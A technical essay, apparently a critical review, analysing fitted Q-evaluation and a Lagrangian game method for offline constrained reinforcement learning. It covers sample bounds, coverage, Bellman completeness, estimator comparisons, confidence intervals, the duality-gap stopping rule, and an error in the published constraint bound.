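The number of rows needed grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the statistical error of a single regression, so halving ε takes about four times as many rows. Earlier analyses of related methods had 1/ε⁴, under which halving ε would take sixteen times as many. C̄ is the largest possible cumulative cost. D, the pseudo-dimension, measures how flexible F is. For a common type of neural network with W weights and L layers, D is at most of the order of W L log W.

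The last term in each bound comes from error in the initial guess and shrinks like γ^{K/2}, where K is the number of iterations. Bringing γ^{K/2} below 1% takes 88 iterations at γ = 0.9 and more than 900 at γ = 0.99.

The factor in front grows with the horizon. At γ = 0.9 it is 30 for FQE and 1,800 for FQI, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 1,000 for FQE and 2 million for FQI. The factor is larger for FQI because FQI has to compare actions, and every wrong choice has its own consequences.

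β_μ measures how well the data cover the state-action pairs that policies could reach. For each number of steps, the probability that a sequence of policies reaches a pair is divided by that pair's share of the data, and the largest ratio over all pairs and sequences is kept. β_μ is a weighted average of these largest ratios, so it is at least 1. Le and colleagues note that considering every sequence of policies is more than FQE needs, since FQE follows only one policy.

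The inherent Bellman errors d and d′ measure how badly F can fail to represent the one-step update of one of its own functions. More data doesn't reduce them.

These bounds show how the error scales, but they are far too large to give a useful guarantee in practice. Suppose per-step costs are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, so that C̄ = 10. Even with perfect coverage, no Bellman error and unlimited iterations, the constants in the appendix imply that guaranteeing an FQE error of at most 1 would take about 46 billion rows, not counting logarithmic factors, while the driving dataset of Le and colleagues has about 94,000.

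The proof also bounds each regression as if the previous Q-function were fixed and the rows independent. But in the algorithm, the previous function is fitted to the same rows, and rows within an episode depend on one another. Using fresh data for every iteration would avoid the reuse but require K times as many rows. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) instead allows the reuse by using bounds that hold for every possible set of targets at once.

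### The combination lock

Poor coverage can greatly increase the amount of data needed. Le and colleagues illustrate this with the combination lock, a chain of N states in which action R moves the agent one state forward and action L sends it back to the start. Only the last state gives a reward. If the behaviour policy takes L with probability at least ν in every state, the chance of reaching the end from the start without a reset is at most (1 − ν)^{N−1}.

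Suppose N is 21 and the behaviour policy flips a coin at each step. It needs twenty R's in a row to reach the last state, which takes about two million steps on average, while a policy that always plays R gets there in twenty. Now suppose the last state has a constraint cost instead of a reward. A log of 10,000 steps will almost certainly contain no visit to it. If FQE starts from zero and keeps a separate value for every state-action pair, it would then estimate G = 0 for a policy that reaches the harmful state every time.

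The resets cause this, not the length of the chain. If L left the agent in place, the coin-flipping policy would reach the end in about 40 steps, and the log would soon have rows from every state. FQE could combine those rows to get the right answer, but importance weighting still could not, because almost no episode would match the evaluated policy at every step.

Le and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the lock breaks their coverage assumption. The main text says β_μ is finite for any finite process, but the appendix gives the lock, which is finite, as a violation. In fact, β_μ is infinite only if some policy can reach a state-action pair that the behaviour policy never produces. If the behaviour policy always has some chance of playing R, β_μ is finite but grows exponentially with N, which is hardly better in practice.

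Missing actions cause the same problem in a single step. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* points out that a good fit on the logged actions can't guarantee a small error on other actions.

### Bellman completeness

The terms d and d′ are zero if F is Bellman complete, meaning that the one-step update of any function in F is also in F. A weaker condition, realizability, only requires F to contain the true Q-functions. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Li and Tewari, 2023) cites a lower bound by Foster and colleagues showing that realizability and good coverage together are not enough for efficient offline learning, so some further assumption is needed, though it need not be completeness.

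A standard two-state example shows how FQE can fail when F contains the true Q-function but not the updates of its other functions. State A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and every cost is zero, so the true Q-function is zero. Let F contain the functions with value θ at A and 2θ at B, which include the true Q-function at θ = 0. With γ = 0.9, updating such a function gives 1.8θ at both states, which isn't in F unless θ is zero. If half the rows come from each state, the least-squares fit replaces θ with 1.08θ. After 50 iterations the estimate is 47 times as large as the initial guess, however much data there is.

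van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the failure to a mismatch in how the two steps measure error. The regression weights errors by how often each pair occurs in the log. The Bellman update is only sure to shrink errors under other measures, such as one weighted by where the evaluated policy spends its time. Their remedy is to weight each row by the ratio of the two shares and leave the rest of FQE alone. In the example this lowers A's weight from 50% to 5%, and θ then shrinks by about 9% per iteration. With exact weights, the method doesn't need completeness. In practice someone has to estimate the weights, which still requires coverage, and the theory doesn't extend to standard neural networks because it assumes a convex class.

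Enlarging F doesn't always reduce the Bellman errors, though Le and colleagues are right that a sufficiently expressive class can generally make them arbitrarily small. Suppose a bus runs round a loop of three stops and earns a reward of 1 on each leg, so its true Q-value at γ = 0.9 is 10 everywhere. The class of constant functions is complete, because updating a constant b gives the constant 1 + 0.9b. Now add a feature that gives the first stop its own value. The update carries that difference back to the stop before it, which has no separate value, so the larger class isn't complete. Completeness returns once every stop has its own value. Enlarging a class can therefore break completeness, as both Hong and colleagues and van der Laan and Kallus stress, so switching to a bigger network isn't automatically safe.

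The designer also can't easily check whether F is good enough. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the inherent Bellman error generally can't be estimated from the data. Checking how closely the fitted Q-function satisfies its own recursion isn't enough either, because if every Q-value is too low by 1 and γ is 0.99, the recursion is off by only 0.01. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) makes the general point that Bellman error is a poor substitute for value error. In that paper, Biswas, Li and Zhu test the recursion over a mixture of one and two steps, which at best roughly halves the worst-case amplification of Bellman error into value error. Intermediate mixtures improved the estimates in some of their harder simulations and robot tasks, but they leave open how to choose the mixture from offline data alone.

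### Comparisons with other estimators

Le and colleagues used FQE and three other methods to estimate the constraint cost of one selected policy in each of their two domains. The other methods were per-decision importance sampling, which weights each step's cost by the probability ratio up to that step, and two doubly robust estimators, one with normalised weights. The team drew random subsets of 10% to 100% of the data, with 30 trials each. In the grid world, FQE was about as accurate as the doubly robust methods, and its estimates approached the true value as the subsets grew. In the driving simulator, it was clearly more accurate than all three.

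In the driving simulator, importance sampling usually gave an estimate of zero. The evaluated policy was deterministic, so a logged step counted only if the old driver had chosen the same action as the policy at every step so far. If the two agreed 90% of the time, about eight of the roughly 1,500 logged episodes would still count after 50 steps and probably none after 100, while the longest episodes lasted 469 steps. An estimated constraint cost of zero looks like perfect compliance. Le and colleagues tried making the evaluated policy slightly random, but the errors remained large.

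The doubly robust estimators failed for a different reason. They relied on a learned model of the simulator, which compressed each image to 32 numbers and predicted the numbers for the next image, and this model predicted poorly several steps ahead. The driving result therefore partly reflects that model's errors. A doubly robust estimator can use FQE's Q-function instead, which would have been a fairer comparison.

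Voloshin, Le and colleagues ran that comparison in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). All three of the original paper's authors took part, so the study isn't independent, but it covers 33 estimators in eight environments and its results don't all favour FQE. No method was consistently best. FQE came within 10% of the best estimator in 23.7% of the conditions, more often than any other direct method the researchers recommend. MAGIC, a hybrid that switches between importance weighting and a direct method, came that close in 30.0% of conditions when it used FQE, and the best pure importance-sampling method did so in 4.7%.

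FQE did best when data were scarce. Hybrid methods did better when the state left out relevant information or when data were plentiful. The mismatch between the new policy and the one that generated the data could matter more than episode length. In one pair of tests, a longer horizon increased errors tenfold, while a comparable increase in policy mismatch increased them a hundredfold. In Enduro, an Atari driving game with 1,000-step episodes, no direct method, including FQE, convincingly beat a naive average of the logged returns, which ignores the new policy.

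Later benchmarks gave similar results. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that every method in the Deep OPE benchmark fell short, but that FQE seemed to be the best overall. It also describes work by Paine and colleagues in which FQE was good enough to choose between training settings. Choosing between settings is easier than checking a constraint. An estimator that underestimates every policy's constraint value by 20% will still rank the policies correctly, but a policy that exceeds the limit can appear to meet it.

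### Confidence intervals

FQE estimates a policy's value but not the error in that estimate. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, use resampling to add a confidence interval. They draw whole episodes from the log with replacement, rerun FQE on the resampled log, and repeat this, typically 100 times in their experiments. The interval comes from the spread of the results around the original estimate. For linear function classes with completeness and adequate data coverage, they prove that the probability that the interval contains the true value converges to the nominal level as the data grow, and that no unbiased estimator has a smaller asymptotic variance than FQE.

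Some earlier work resampled single rows, which ignores the dependence within episodes. In a small grid problem, this produced an irregular and wrong error distribution, while resampling whole episodes came close to the true one. Resampling episodes also gave much narrower confidence intervals than general concentration inequalities. With 10 episodes the intervals were too narrow, and Hao and colleagues recommend the method for more than 50. They obtained good results with neural networks in a sepsis simulator, but their theory doesn't cover neural networks. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) extends the bootstrap to non-linear function classes.

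To check a constraint, one would naturally compare the upper end of the interval for G with τ. But resampling only measures the error from having a finite sample. In the combination lock, if the log never reaches the harmful state, every resample gives an estimate of zero, so the interval has zero width around the wrong answer. The intervals also assume that the policy was fixed in advance, whereas the game chooses its policies using the same log. Holding back some episodes for a final evaluation would fix this second problem.

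Medical researchers cannot simply try out a policy, so they have added other checks to FQE. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) reports both FQE and weighted importance sampling estimates, with interval widths for each. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) trains a network to recognise state-action pairs similar to those in the data, keeps the 10% of candidate policies that the data cover best, and then picks the one with the highest FQE value. This screening guards against choosing a policy because FQE overestimates its value, but it can also discard a better policy that doctors rarely tried.

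## The estimated duality gap as a stopping rule and a certificate

FQE gives the algorithm an estimated main cost Ĉ and constraint cost Ĝ for every policy it plays, and the algorithm uses these estimates to decide when to stop. After each round it computes two numbers. The upper value is the most that the penalty player could extract from the current mixture:

L̂_max = Ĉ(mixture) + B × (largest estimated excess over any limit, or zero if there is none).

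The lower value is the least that any policy would pay against the average multipliers λ̄. To find it, the algorithm runs FQI again on the cost c + λ̄g, evaluates the resulting policy π̃ with FQE, and sets

L̂_min = Ĉ(π̃) + λ̄(Ĝ(π̃) − τ).

The difference between them is the estimated duality gap. Once it is at most ω, the algorithm stops and returns the mixture.

If the estimates were exact and π̃ were the best response, a gap of ω would guarantee that the mixture's main cost is at most ω above C*, the main cost of the best permitted policy. The best permitted policy breaks no limit, so its Lagrangian is at most C* for any multipliers, and the lower value therefore can't exceed C*. The mixture's main cost can't exceed the upper value, so it exceeds C* by at most the gap. The designer can check this guarantee without knowing C*.

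With the same policies F and S, B = 30 and η = 1, the mixture after nine rounds holds two copies of F and seven of S. Its main cost is 5.11, and its constraint cost is 0.067. That is under the limit of 0.1, so the worst multiplier is zero and the upper value is 5.11. The average multiplier is 13.76, the best reply to it is S, and the lower value is 6 − 0.1 × 13.76 = 4.62. The gap is therefore 0.49, slightly more than the 0.44 by which the mixture's main cost exceeds the optimum of 4.67. The gap doesn't shrink steadily. It was 0.23 after round 7, grew over the next two rounds, when S was chosen, and drops to 0.17 after round 10, when F is chosen again.

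The gap is also the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from its average play. Agarwal and colleagues require each gain to be below a tolerance. After nine rounds, the penalty player could gain 0.46 and the policy player only 0.03, which shows that the mixture is too cautious.

The gap needs to include both players' gains. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* defines its gap as the difference between the best single classifier and the current mixture at the same multipliers, which covers only one player, and treats a small value as closeness to a saddle point (the equilibrium of the game). In the example, always playing F has a gap of zero by this definition at λ = 13.33, even though its constraint cost is three times the limit.

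### How many rounds the theorem asks for

Le and colleagues bound the gap in their Theorem 4.1. After T rounds,

L̂_max − L̂_min ≤ 2B ln(m + 1)/(ηT) + 2ηBḠ²,

where Ḡ is the largest possible cumulative constraint cost. The first term shrinks as the rounds go on. The second doesn't, because the step size is fixed. Setting η = ω/(4Ḡ²B) makes the second term ω/2, and the first also falls to ω/2 after

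T = 16B²Ḡ² ln(m + 1)/ω²

rounds. With one constraint, Ḡ = 1, B = 30 and ω = 0.1, that is about a million rounds with a step size near 0.0008. At 50 iterations per run of FQI or FQE, a million rounds would take 300 million regressions.

The proof starts from the regret bound for exponentiated gradient. On average, the penalty player does at most r_T worse than the best fixed multipliers would have done. Since every π_t is a best response, neither player could gain more than r_T by deviating from the average play, so the gap is at most 2r_T. Le and colleagues give a shorter argument for their meta-algorithm that counts the regret only once instead of twice. Applied here, it would reduce the required number of rounds to about 250,000.

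The formula of Agarwal and colleagues gave about 10,000 rounds for the two-policy example, a hundred times fewer. A factor of 25 comes from the range of the constraint, since F and S are at most 0.2 from the limit and the theorem allows for a distance of 1. The remaining factor of 4 comes from applying the tolerance to the whole gap instead of to each player's share.

The example reaches that tolerance after 19 rounds. The theorem gives no useful bound for the grid-world experiment, because the step size of 50 used there makes the second term alone 3,000, while the main cost always lies between −1 and 0. The gap still fell quickly in that experiment, but the theorem doesn't predict this.

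The returned mixture can also violate a constraint when the gap is small, even according to the estimates. Le and colleagues prove that when the algorithm stops, the largest estimated excess over a constraint's limit is at most 2(C̄ + ω)/B. For the grid world with ω = 0.1, this bound is 0.073, so the estimated constraint cost could be as high as 0.173 against a limit of 0.1. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019) handles the same problem in fair classification by tightening the constraint in advance by twice the tolerance of the approximate saddle point. It's simpler to check the mixture's Ĝ before returning the mixture, since the algorithm has already computed Ĝ. Both remedies address only the error from stopping the game early.

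### When the policy search falls short

The upper value is easy to compute from the estimates, but the lower value is much harder because it requires a minimum over every policy. FQI supplies only one candidate. If a better policy exists, the computed lower value is too high and the estimated gap is too small.

Suppose that after nine rounds FQI fails to find S and returns a wasteful policy W, with a main cost of 5.05 and a constraint cost exactly at the limit. The Lagrangian of W is 5.05 whatever the multiplier, so the computed gap is 5.11 − 5.05 = 0.06. With ω = 0.1 the algorithm stops, although the correct gap is 0.49. If W's main cost were 5.20, the computed gap would be −0.09. A negative gap is impossible with exact best responses, so it shows that the search has failed, but under the rule as written the algorithm still stops.

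The convergence proof rules this out by assuming that each π_t exactly minimises the Lagrangian built from FQE estimates. FQI fits its own Q-function instead of using those estimates, so the two procedures can rank policies differently even when both are fairly accurate.

A partial remedy takes little extra computation, because the algorithm has already estimated Ĉ and Ĝ for every policy it has played. It can compute each one's Lagrangian at λ̄ and use the lowest as the lower value. In the example, this brings back S and the gap of 0.49. It also rules out negative gaps, since the best policy in a mixture can't be worse than the mixture's average. It would still miss a better policy that FQI has never found.

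### Errors that both values share

More seriously, the upper and lower values come from the same estimator. If FQE overstates every main cost by the same amount, both values rise by that amount and the gap doesn't change. If FQE understates every constraint cost by b, the algorithm solves the problem with the limit τ + b instead of τ, and the gap measures how well it has solved that looser problem.

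Unequal errors can also go undetected. Suppose FQE estimates F's constraint cost as 0.2 when it is 0.3, and estimates everything else correctly. The estimated Lagrangians are 2 + 0.1λ for F and 6 − 0.1λ for S, which are equal at λ = 20. The game's solution is an even mixture of F and S with an estimated constraint cost of 0.1, exactly at the limit. The upper and lower values are both 4, so the estimated gap is zero.

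The true constraint cost of this mixture is 0.15, which is 50% over the limit. With the true costs, the upper value would be 4 + 30 × 0.05 = 5.5 and the gap would be 1.5. The estimated main cost of 4 is also lower than any permitted policy can achieve, but the designer cannot know that. Running more rounds would bring the mixture closer to the wrong answer.

The estimated duality gap measures optimisation error, meaning how far the game is from equilibrium on the estimated costs. It doesn't measure estimation error, the difference between the estimated costs and the real ones. In the preprint's abstract, Le and colleagues presented FQE as a way to certify that a policy meets its constraints. They removed the mention of certification from the published abstract, but still call FQE "ultimately responsible for certifying constraint satisfaction" in the published text. Certification does depend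 on FQE, but it also requires a bound on FQE's error, which the stopping rule doesn't include.

Underestimates are the more likely error here, because searching for low estimated costs favours policies whose costs are underestimated. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a similar bias in online learning, particularly while a policy is over its limit.

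### Fresh data for the penalties

Even unbiased estimates can be misleading when they are used to search for a policy that meets a limit. Suppose twenty candidate policies all have a true constraint cost of 0.12 against a limit of 0.1, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each policy has a 16% chance of seeming to meet the limit, but the chance that at least one does is 97%. If the designer picks one that seems to pass and estimates its cost again from data not used in the search, it again has only a 16% chance of passing.

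*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) uses fresh data within the game itself. One player fits the classifier on a training set, and the other sets the penalties using violations on a separate validation set. Because the players' payoffs are computed on different data, the game is no longer zero-sum and the usual convergence argument doesn't apply. The paper's theoretical algorithms use a modified game with a weight on the main objective as well as on each constraint.

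The error in the constraints no longer depends on how complex the classifier is. It depends on the size of the validation set and the number of constraints, because a few multipliers can't overfit much. For one constraint with values between 0 and 1 and 5,000 validation examples, the bound is about 0.03 at 95% confidence, whatever the model's size. Failing to reach equilibrium exactly adds a further term.

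They tested the idea on four classification problems and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table shows the version closest to the ordinary Lagrangian game. The one-dataset version trained on the union of both sets, so both versions used the same amount of data. A negative violation means that the classifier satisfied every constraint with slack.

| Problem | Largest test violation, one dataset | Largest test violation, two datasets | Test error, one dataset | Test error, two datasets |
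|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | 0.001 | −0.012 | 0.181 | 0.195 |
| Matching business listings | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.232 | 0.267 |
| High incomes | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.156 | 0.165 |
| Reoffending | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.349 | 0.378 |

The one-dataset version had violations of at most 0.001 on its training data in all four problems. Its violations on test data therefore come from the difference between the sample and the population, which no stopping rule computed on the training data could detect. Using separate data made the violations clearly smaller in three problems but left them almost unchanged in the fourth, business listings. Classification errors rose in all four. The practical algorithms in these tests also lack the theoretical guarantees.

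The batch policy game could easily use the same split, with FQI running on some episodes and FQE on the rest, though Le and colleagues use the whole dataset for both. The benefit would probably be smaller than in classification. A classifier can be checked directly against held-out labels, but FQE would still have to estimate the new policy's cost from held-out episodes of the old one. If F's estimate of 0.2 comes from a function class that can't represent its costs, or from states the drivers never reached, a second batch of logs from the same drivers will give 0.2 again.

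Splitting the data also leaves less for choosing a policy and less for testing it. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *SNPL* for one-step decisions, such as whether to send a customer a text message. When effects are small compared with the noise, a policy that looks safe on one half of the data often fails the test on the other half. The alternative is to use all the data for both steps and widen the confidence bounds enough to cover every candidate policy. Under their formula, the main part of the margin more than doubles when the bounds cover a million candidates instead of one, so restoring the original precision takes about five times as much data.

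Their own method adds noise to the selection step so that no single record can influence the choice much. This limits overfitting, so the whole dataset can be used both to choose a policy and to test it. On real data about text messages from a technology company, it detected safe policies up to four times as often as the alternatives. The analysis assumes a finite list of candidate policies and known probabilities for the logged actions, whereas in Le and colleagues' setting the policies come from neural networks and the behaviour policy may be unknown.

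### Upper bounds on the constraint cost

Another fix is to compare τ with an upper confidence bound on G instead of the estimate itself. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a similar rule. It estimates the new policy's cost from episodes of the policy in use, computes a one-sided upper bound with Student's t-test, and releases the new policy only if the bound is below the threshold.

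This can take a lot of data even in the best case. Suppose a designer could run the new policy and saw it fall into a hole in 8% of episodes, with a limit of 10%. The designer would need about 500 episodes to get a 95% upper bound below the limit. Off-policy estimates are usually noisier, so they need more.

The t-test also assumes that the average estimate is roughly normal. With long episodes, this assumption can fail in a way that lets a policy pass when it violates the constraints. In the driving simulator, for example, importance sampling could easily give every held-out episode an estimate of zero. The standard deviation and the upper bound would then also be zero, and the policy would pass with apparent certainty.

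The finite-sample bound of Cho and colleagues avoids this problem. Besides the usual term for the observed variance, it has a term proportional to 1/c, where c is the smallest probability with which the logging policy takes any action. For a single policy and outcome, with c = 0.1 and 100,000 records, this term adds only about 0.002. But if we treat an episode of twenty coin-flip choices as one decision, c is about one in a million, and it takes more than 200 million episodes to bring the term below 0.1. The bound is then too loose to justify approving a policy, so it doesn't lead us to approve one by mistake.

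Other methods apply the margin during training. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost models on the same data and compares their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation with the budget. This makes the method more cautious where the models disagree, but it also rules out some safe policies. COptiDICE, a 2022 method that corrects for the data distribution, also trains against an upper bound on cost.

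In the two-policy game, adding 0.05 to every estimated constraint cost would fix the earlier failure. F's estimated cost becomes 0.25 and S's becomes 0.05, so the game settles on playing F in a quarter of the rounds. The true constraint cost is then 0.075, and the main cost is 5, compared with the optimum of 4.67. A margin of 0.034 would have been enough, but the designer would have to know the size of FQE's error to know that.

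Disagreement between models is an unreliable guide to that size. If all the models share the bias and estimate F's cost at about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.01, adding three standard deviations gives only 0.23, not 0.3. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* instead uses a method that stores the high-cost states it has met and adds an extra cost near them. This doesn't depend on disagreement, but an offline learner could do it only for harmful states in the log.

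### Declining to return a policy

A small estimated duality gap is informative as a certificate only if the algorithm can also finish without one. The algorithm of Le and colleagues cannot, because it runs until the estimated gap is small and then returns a mixture of policies.

*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) outlines a procedure that does not always return a policy. It starts from the cost of the behaviour policy, which can be estimated directly from the log. With 5,000 logged episodes, as in Le and colleagues' grid world, a 95% upper confidence bound on the behaviour policy's failure rate can be only 0.017 above the observed rate. The designer then needs a model only for the change from the old policy to the new one. The procedure keeps this change small where data are scarce and adds an allowance for the model's error. If the total is above the limit, it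 reports that it has found no solution. The guarantee applies to problems with finitely many states and assumes that the designer knows the behaviour policy or can estimate it.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, avoid off-policy evaluation by certifying something easier, that at most 25% of the episodes selected for training are unsafe. They score whole logged episodes for safety and train a policy to imitate those with the highest scores. To choose the cut-off, they draw 200 episodes at random, check only whether each went over its cost budget, and use the results to test the 25% limit. At the strictest cut-off, which keeps the top 15%, about 30 of the 200 qualify, and the test passes if at most four of those are unsafe. If it fails, the method labels its fallback selection as uncertified.

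Haroon and Fleming evaluated the method on fifteen simulated robot tasks. It certified the selection in four, and in all four the imitating policy's average cost stayed within budget. Policies from the full procedure met the budget in twelve of the fifteen, so an uncertified policy was often still safe. In one uncertified swimming task, though, the average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even in the certified tasks, the guarantee covers only the training episodes, and they measure the policy's cost by running it in the simulator.

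They also point out that the error rate is easy to misread. The procedure has at most a 10% chance of issuing a false certificate, counted over all random draws. If it issued certificates in only 12% of draws and false ones in 10% of all draws, the guarantee would hold, although five out of six certificates would be false.

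## What the method guarantees on cost and performance

A guarantee about the returned policy has to cover three sources of error: the gap that remains when the game stops, FQI's failure to find the best policy, and FQE's mistakes in estimating costs. Le and colleagues combine them in Theorem 4.4, which they use to show that the returned mixture's cost is at most slightly higher than the best permitted policy's and that each constraint is "approximately satisfied with high probability". Guaranteeing exact satisfaction would require setting a stricter limit than the one the designer wants to meet.

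"Approximately" means that the mixture's average constraint cost may exceed the limit by a stated amount. "With high probability" means that there is a probability of up to δ that the dataset is unrepresentative, in which case the theorem does not bound the objective cost or the constraint cost.

### The statement

Write π̂ for the returned mixture and π* for the best permitted policy. The largest possible cumulative value of the penalised cost c + λg is V̄ = C̄ + BḠ. The theorem assumes that the coverage coefficient β_μ is finite and that the function class is Bellman complete, so the inherent Bellman errors vanish. Except with probability at most δ, the two costs then satisfy

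C(π̂) ≤ C(π*) + ω + (4 + B)γ/(1 − γ)³ × [√β_μ ε + 2γ^{K/2} V̄], and

G(π̂) ≤ τ + 2(V̄ + ω)/B + √γ/(1 − γ)^{3/2} × [√β_μ ε + 2γ^{K/2} V̄/√(1 − γ)],

provided that the number of rows n is at least of the order of

(V̄⁴/ε²) × (log(K(m + 1)/δ) + D log(V̄²/ε²) + log D).

As before, ε is the statistical error of a single regression, K is the number of iterations, and D measures the flexibility of the function class. The paper's main text introduces C̄ and Ḡ as caps on the cost of one step, but the proof requires caps on cumulative cost, so here they denote cumulative caps.

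### Deriving the cost bound

Let E_FQI be the most that the Lagrangian of FQI's policy can exceed its minimum, and let E_FQE be the maximum error in FQE's estimate of any one cost. The proof has five steps.

1. In round t, FQI returns a policy whose Lagrangian is at most E_FQI above the minimum for λ_t. The best permitted policy breaks no limit, so its own Lagrangian is at most C(π*). Therefore L(π_t, λ_t) ≤ C(π*) + E_FQI.
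2. The algorithm only has estimates. FQE can be wrong by E_FQE on the main cost and again on each constraint cost, and the multipliers on the constraint costs add up to at most B. The estimated Lagrangian is therefore at most (1 + B)E_FQE above the true one.
3. Averaged over the rounds, the estimated Lagrangian is at most C(π*) + E_FQI + (1 + B)E_FQE.
4. By the no-regret property, the penalty player's average payoff is within ω of what the best fixed multipliers would have earned against the mixture. Multipliers of zero would have earned Ĉ(π̂), so Ĉ(π̂) is at most ω above the average in step 3.
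5. The mixture's true main cost is at most E_FQE above its estimate.

Together,

C(π̂) ≤ C(π*) + ω + E_FQI + (2 + B)E_FQE.

This line is more useful than the final theorem because a designer can insert whatever errors seem realistic. Suppose that B = 30 and ω = 0.1, that FQI always comes within 0.5 of the lowest Lagrangian, and that FQE is never off by more than 0.01. The mixture costs at most 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.92 more than the best permitted policy. The FQE error of 0.01 contributes 0.32 because the penalties can multiply it by 30.

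Step 4 is not justified, because the algorithm stops when the estimated duality gap is at most ω, and this doesn't imply that the penalty player's regret is at most ω. With policies F and S and a step size of 50, the multiplier cycles through 15, 0.20 and 29.80, and the duality gap settles at 0.17. The penalty player's payoff averages 3.19 over a cycle, but the best fixed multiplier would have given 4.67, so the regret is 1.48. With ω = 0.2, the algorithm would stop even though the inequality in step 4 is false.

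The bound holds without that inequality. The stopping test directly ensures that the upper value is at most ω above the lower value. The lower value is the estimated Lagrangian of the policy FQI returns for the average multipliers, and steps 1 and 2 apply to that policy as they do to π_t. The resulting bound is the same, including the constants.

### What the numbers come to

To finish the proof, Le and colleagues insert their bounds for FQI and FQE. FQI contributes a factor of 2γ/(1 − γ)³ on the regression error, and FQE contributes √γ/(1 − γ)^{3/2}, weighted by 2 + B. To simplify the formula, they replace FQE's factor with the larger γ/(1 − γ)³, which is valid for any discount above about 0.38. The coefficients 2 and 2 + B then add up to the 4 + B in the guarantee.

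With γ = 0.95 and B = 30, the factor in the theorem is about 258,000, before multiplying by √β_μ for coverage. Without the simplification, it would be about 18,000, of which FQI accounts for 15,200. The simplified formula is therefore about 14 times looser, and it overstates the effect of the weight B on FQE's error.

Neither figure is useful for certifying a real system. With the grid world's cost ranges, where C̄ and Ḡ are both 1, and perfect coverage, reducing the regression part of the cost bound to 0.1 would take about 3 × 10²² rows under the appendix's constants, ignoring logarithmic factors. With the factor of 18,000, it would still take more than 10²⁰ rows. The grid-world log has 5,000 episodes. Reducing the error from the initial guess to 0.1 would take about 740 iterations in every run of FQI and FQE, which is possible.

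The theorem is better read as a description of how the data requirement scales. Hong and colleagues restate the requirement as proportional to 1/((1 − γ)¹⁰ε²), where ε is now the error in the final policy. Four of the ten powers come from V̄⁴, since cumulative costs can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) times the cost of a step. The other six come from squaring the factor 1/(1 − γ)³. Raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore multiplies the requirement by 1,024. This is an upper bound, so the data the algorithm actually needs may grow much more slowly.

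### The constraint lemma

The bound on constraint costs starts from the stopping test. When the algorithm stops, the upper value, Ĉ(π̂) plus B times the largest estimated excess, is at most ω above the lower value. If some policy π meets every limit on the estimates, the lower value can't exceed Ĉ(π). So

B × (largest estimated excess) ≤ Ĉ(π) − Ĉ(π̂) + ω.

The mixture is penalized by B for each unit by which it exceeds a limit, and it can gain only a lower main cost by doing so. If main costs lie between 0 and C̄, that gain is at most C̄, and the estimated excess is at most (C̄ + ω)/B. The published bound, in Lemma C.2, is 2(C̄ + ω)/B, which is twice as large because the proof uses the stopping test twice and allows main costs of either sign. Both bounds go to zero as B grows.

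Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar lemma for classifiers, but they first loosen the limits in the estimated problem by the size of the estimation error, so the best classifier that meets the true limits also meets the loosened ones on the estimates. Le and colleagues leave the limits unchanged and assume that some policy meets them on the estimates.

### A substitution that empties the constraint bound

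The lemma has C̄ in the numerator, but the theorem has V̄. The change happens just before the last line of the proof, which observes that 2(C̄ + ω)/B is at most 2(V̄ + ω)/B and carries on with the larger expression. The inequality is true, but V̄ contains B:

2(V̄ + ω)/B = 2Ḡ + 2(C̄ + ω)/B.

This is at least 2Ḡ for any B, and no policy can have a constraint cost above Ḡ. The printed bound therefore holds for every policy, however much it violates the constraint. In the grid world, with ω = 0.1 and perfect estimates, the printed bound allows a constraint cost of about 2.17, compared with 0.173 under the lemma, even though this cost is the probability of falling into a hole and cannot exceed 1.

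Le and colleagues print the same V̄ term in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, so the review process didn't catch the error. In both versions, they claim that each constraint is approximately satisfied if B and K are large enough and ε is small enough. That doesn't follow from the theorem as printed, but it would with C̄ in place of V̄. Leaving out one unnecessary step, which nothing else in the proof depends on, fixes the error.

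The corrected bound still ignores the possibility that FQI misses a better policy, which makes the stopping test too easy to pass. Repeating the argument with FQI's actual reply gives

largest true excess ≤ (C̄ + ω + E_FQI)/B + (2 + 2/B)E_FQE.

At γ = 0.95 and B = 30, the factor multiplying the regression error rises from 87 in the printed constraint bound to about 690 in this version, mostly because of FQI. This version also doesn't need the assumption that some policy's estimated costs meet the limits, because it compares the mixture with π* using the true costs.

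### Choosing B

A larger B reduces the violation the lemma allows, but gives more weight to FQE's errors in the cost bound and increases the range of the penalised cost. The table shows the effect for γ = 0.95, ω = 0.1 and C̄ = Ḡ = 1. The last column is for a fixed regression error ε and omits logarithmic factors.

| B | Violation allowed by Lemma C.2 | Factor in the cost bound, as printed | Same factor before simplification | Rows needed, relative to B = 10 |
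|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 106,000 | 16,200 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.073 | 258,000 | 18,000 | 63 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 790,000 | 24,100 | 7,100 |
| 300 | 0.0073 | 2,310,000 | 41,500 | 561,000 |

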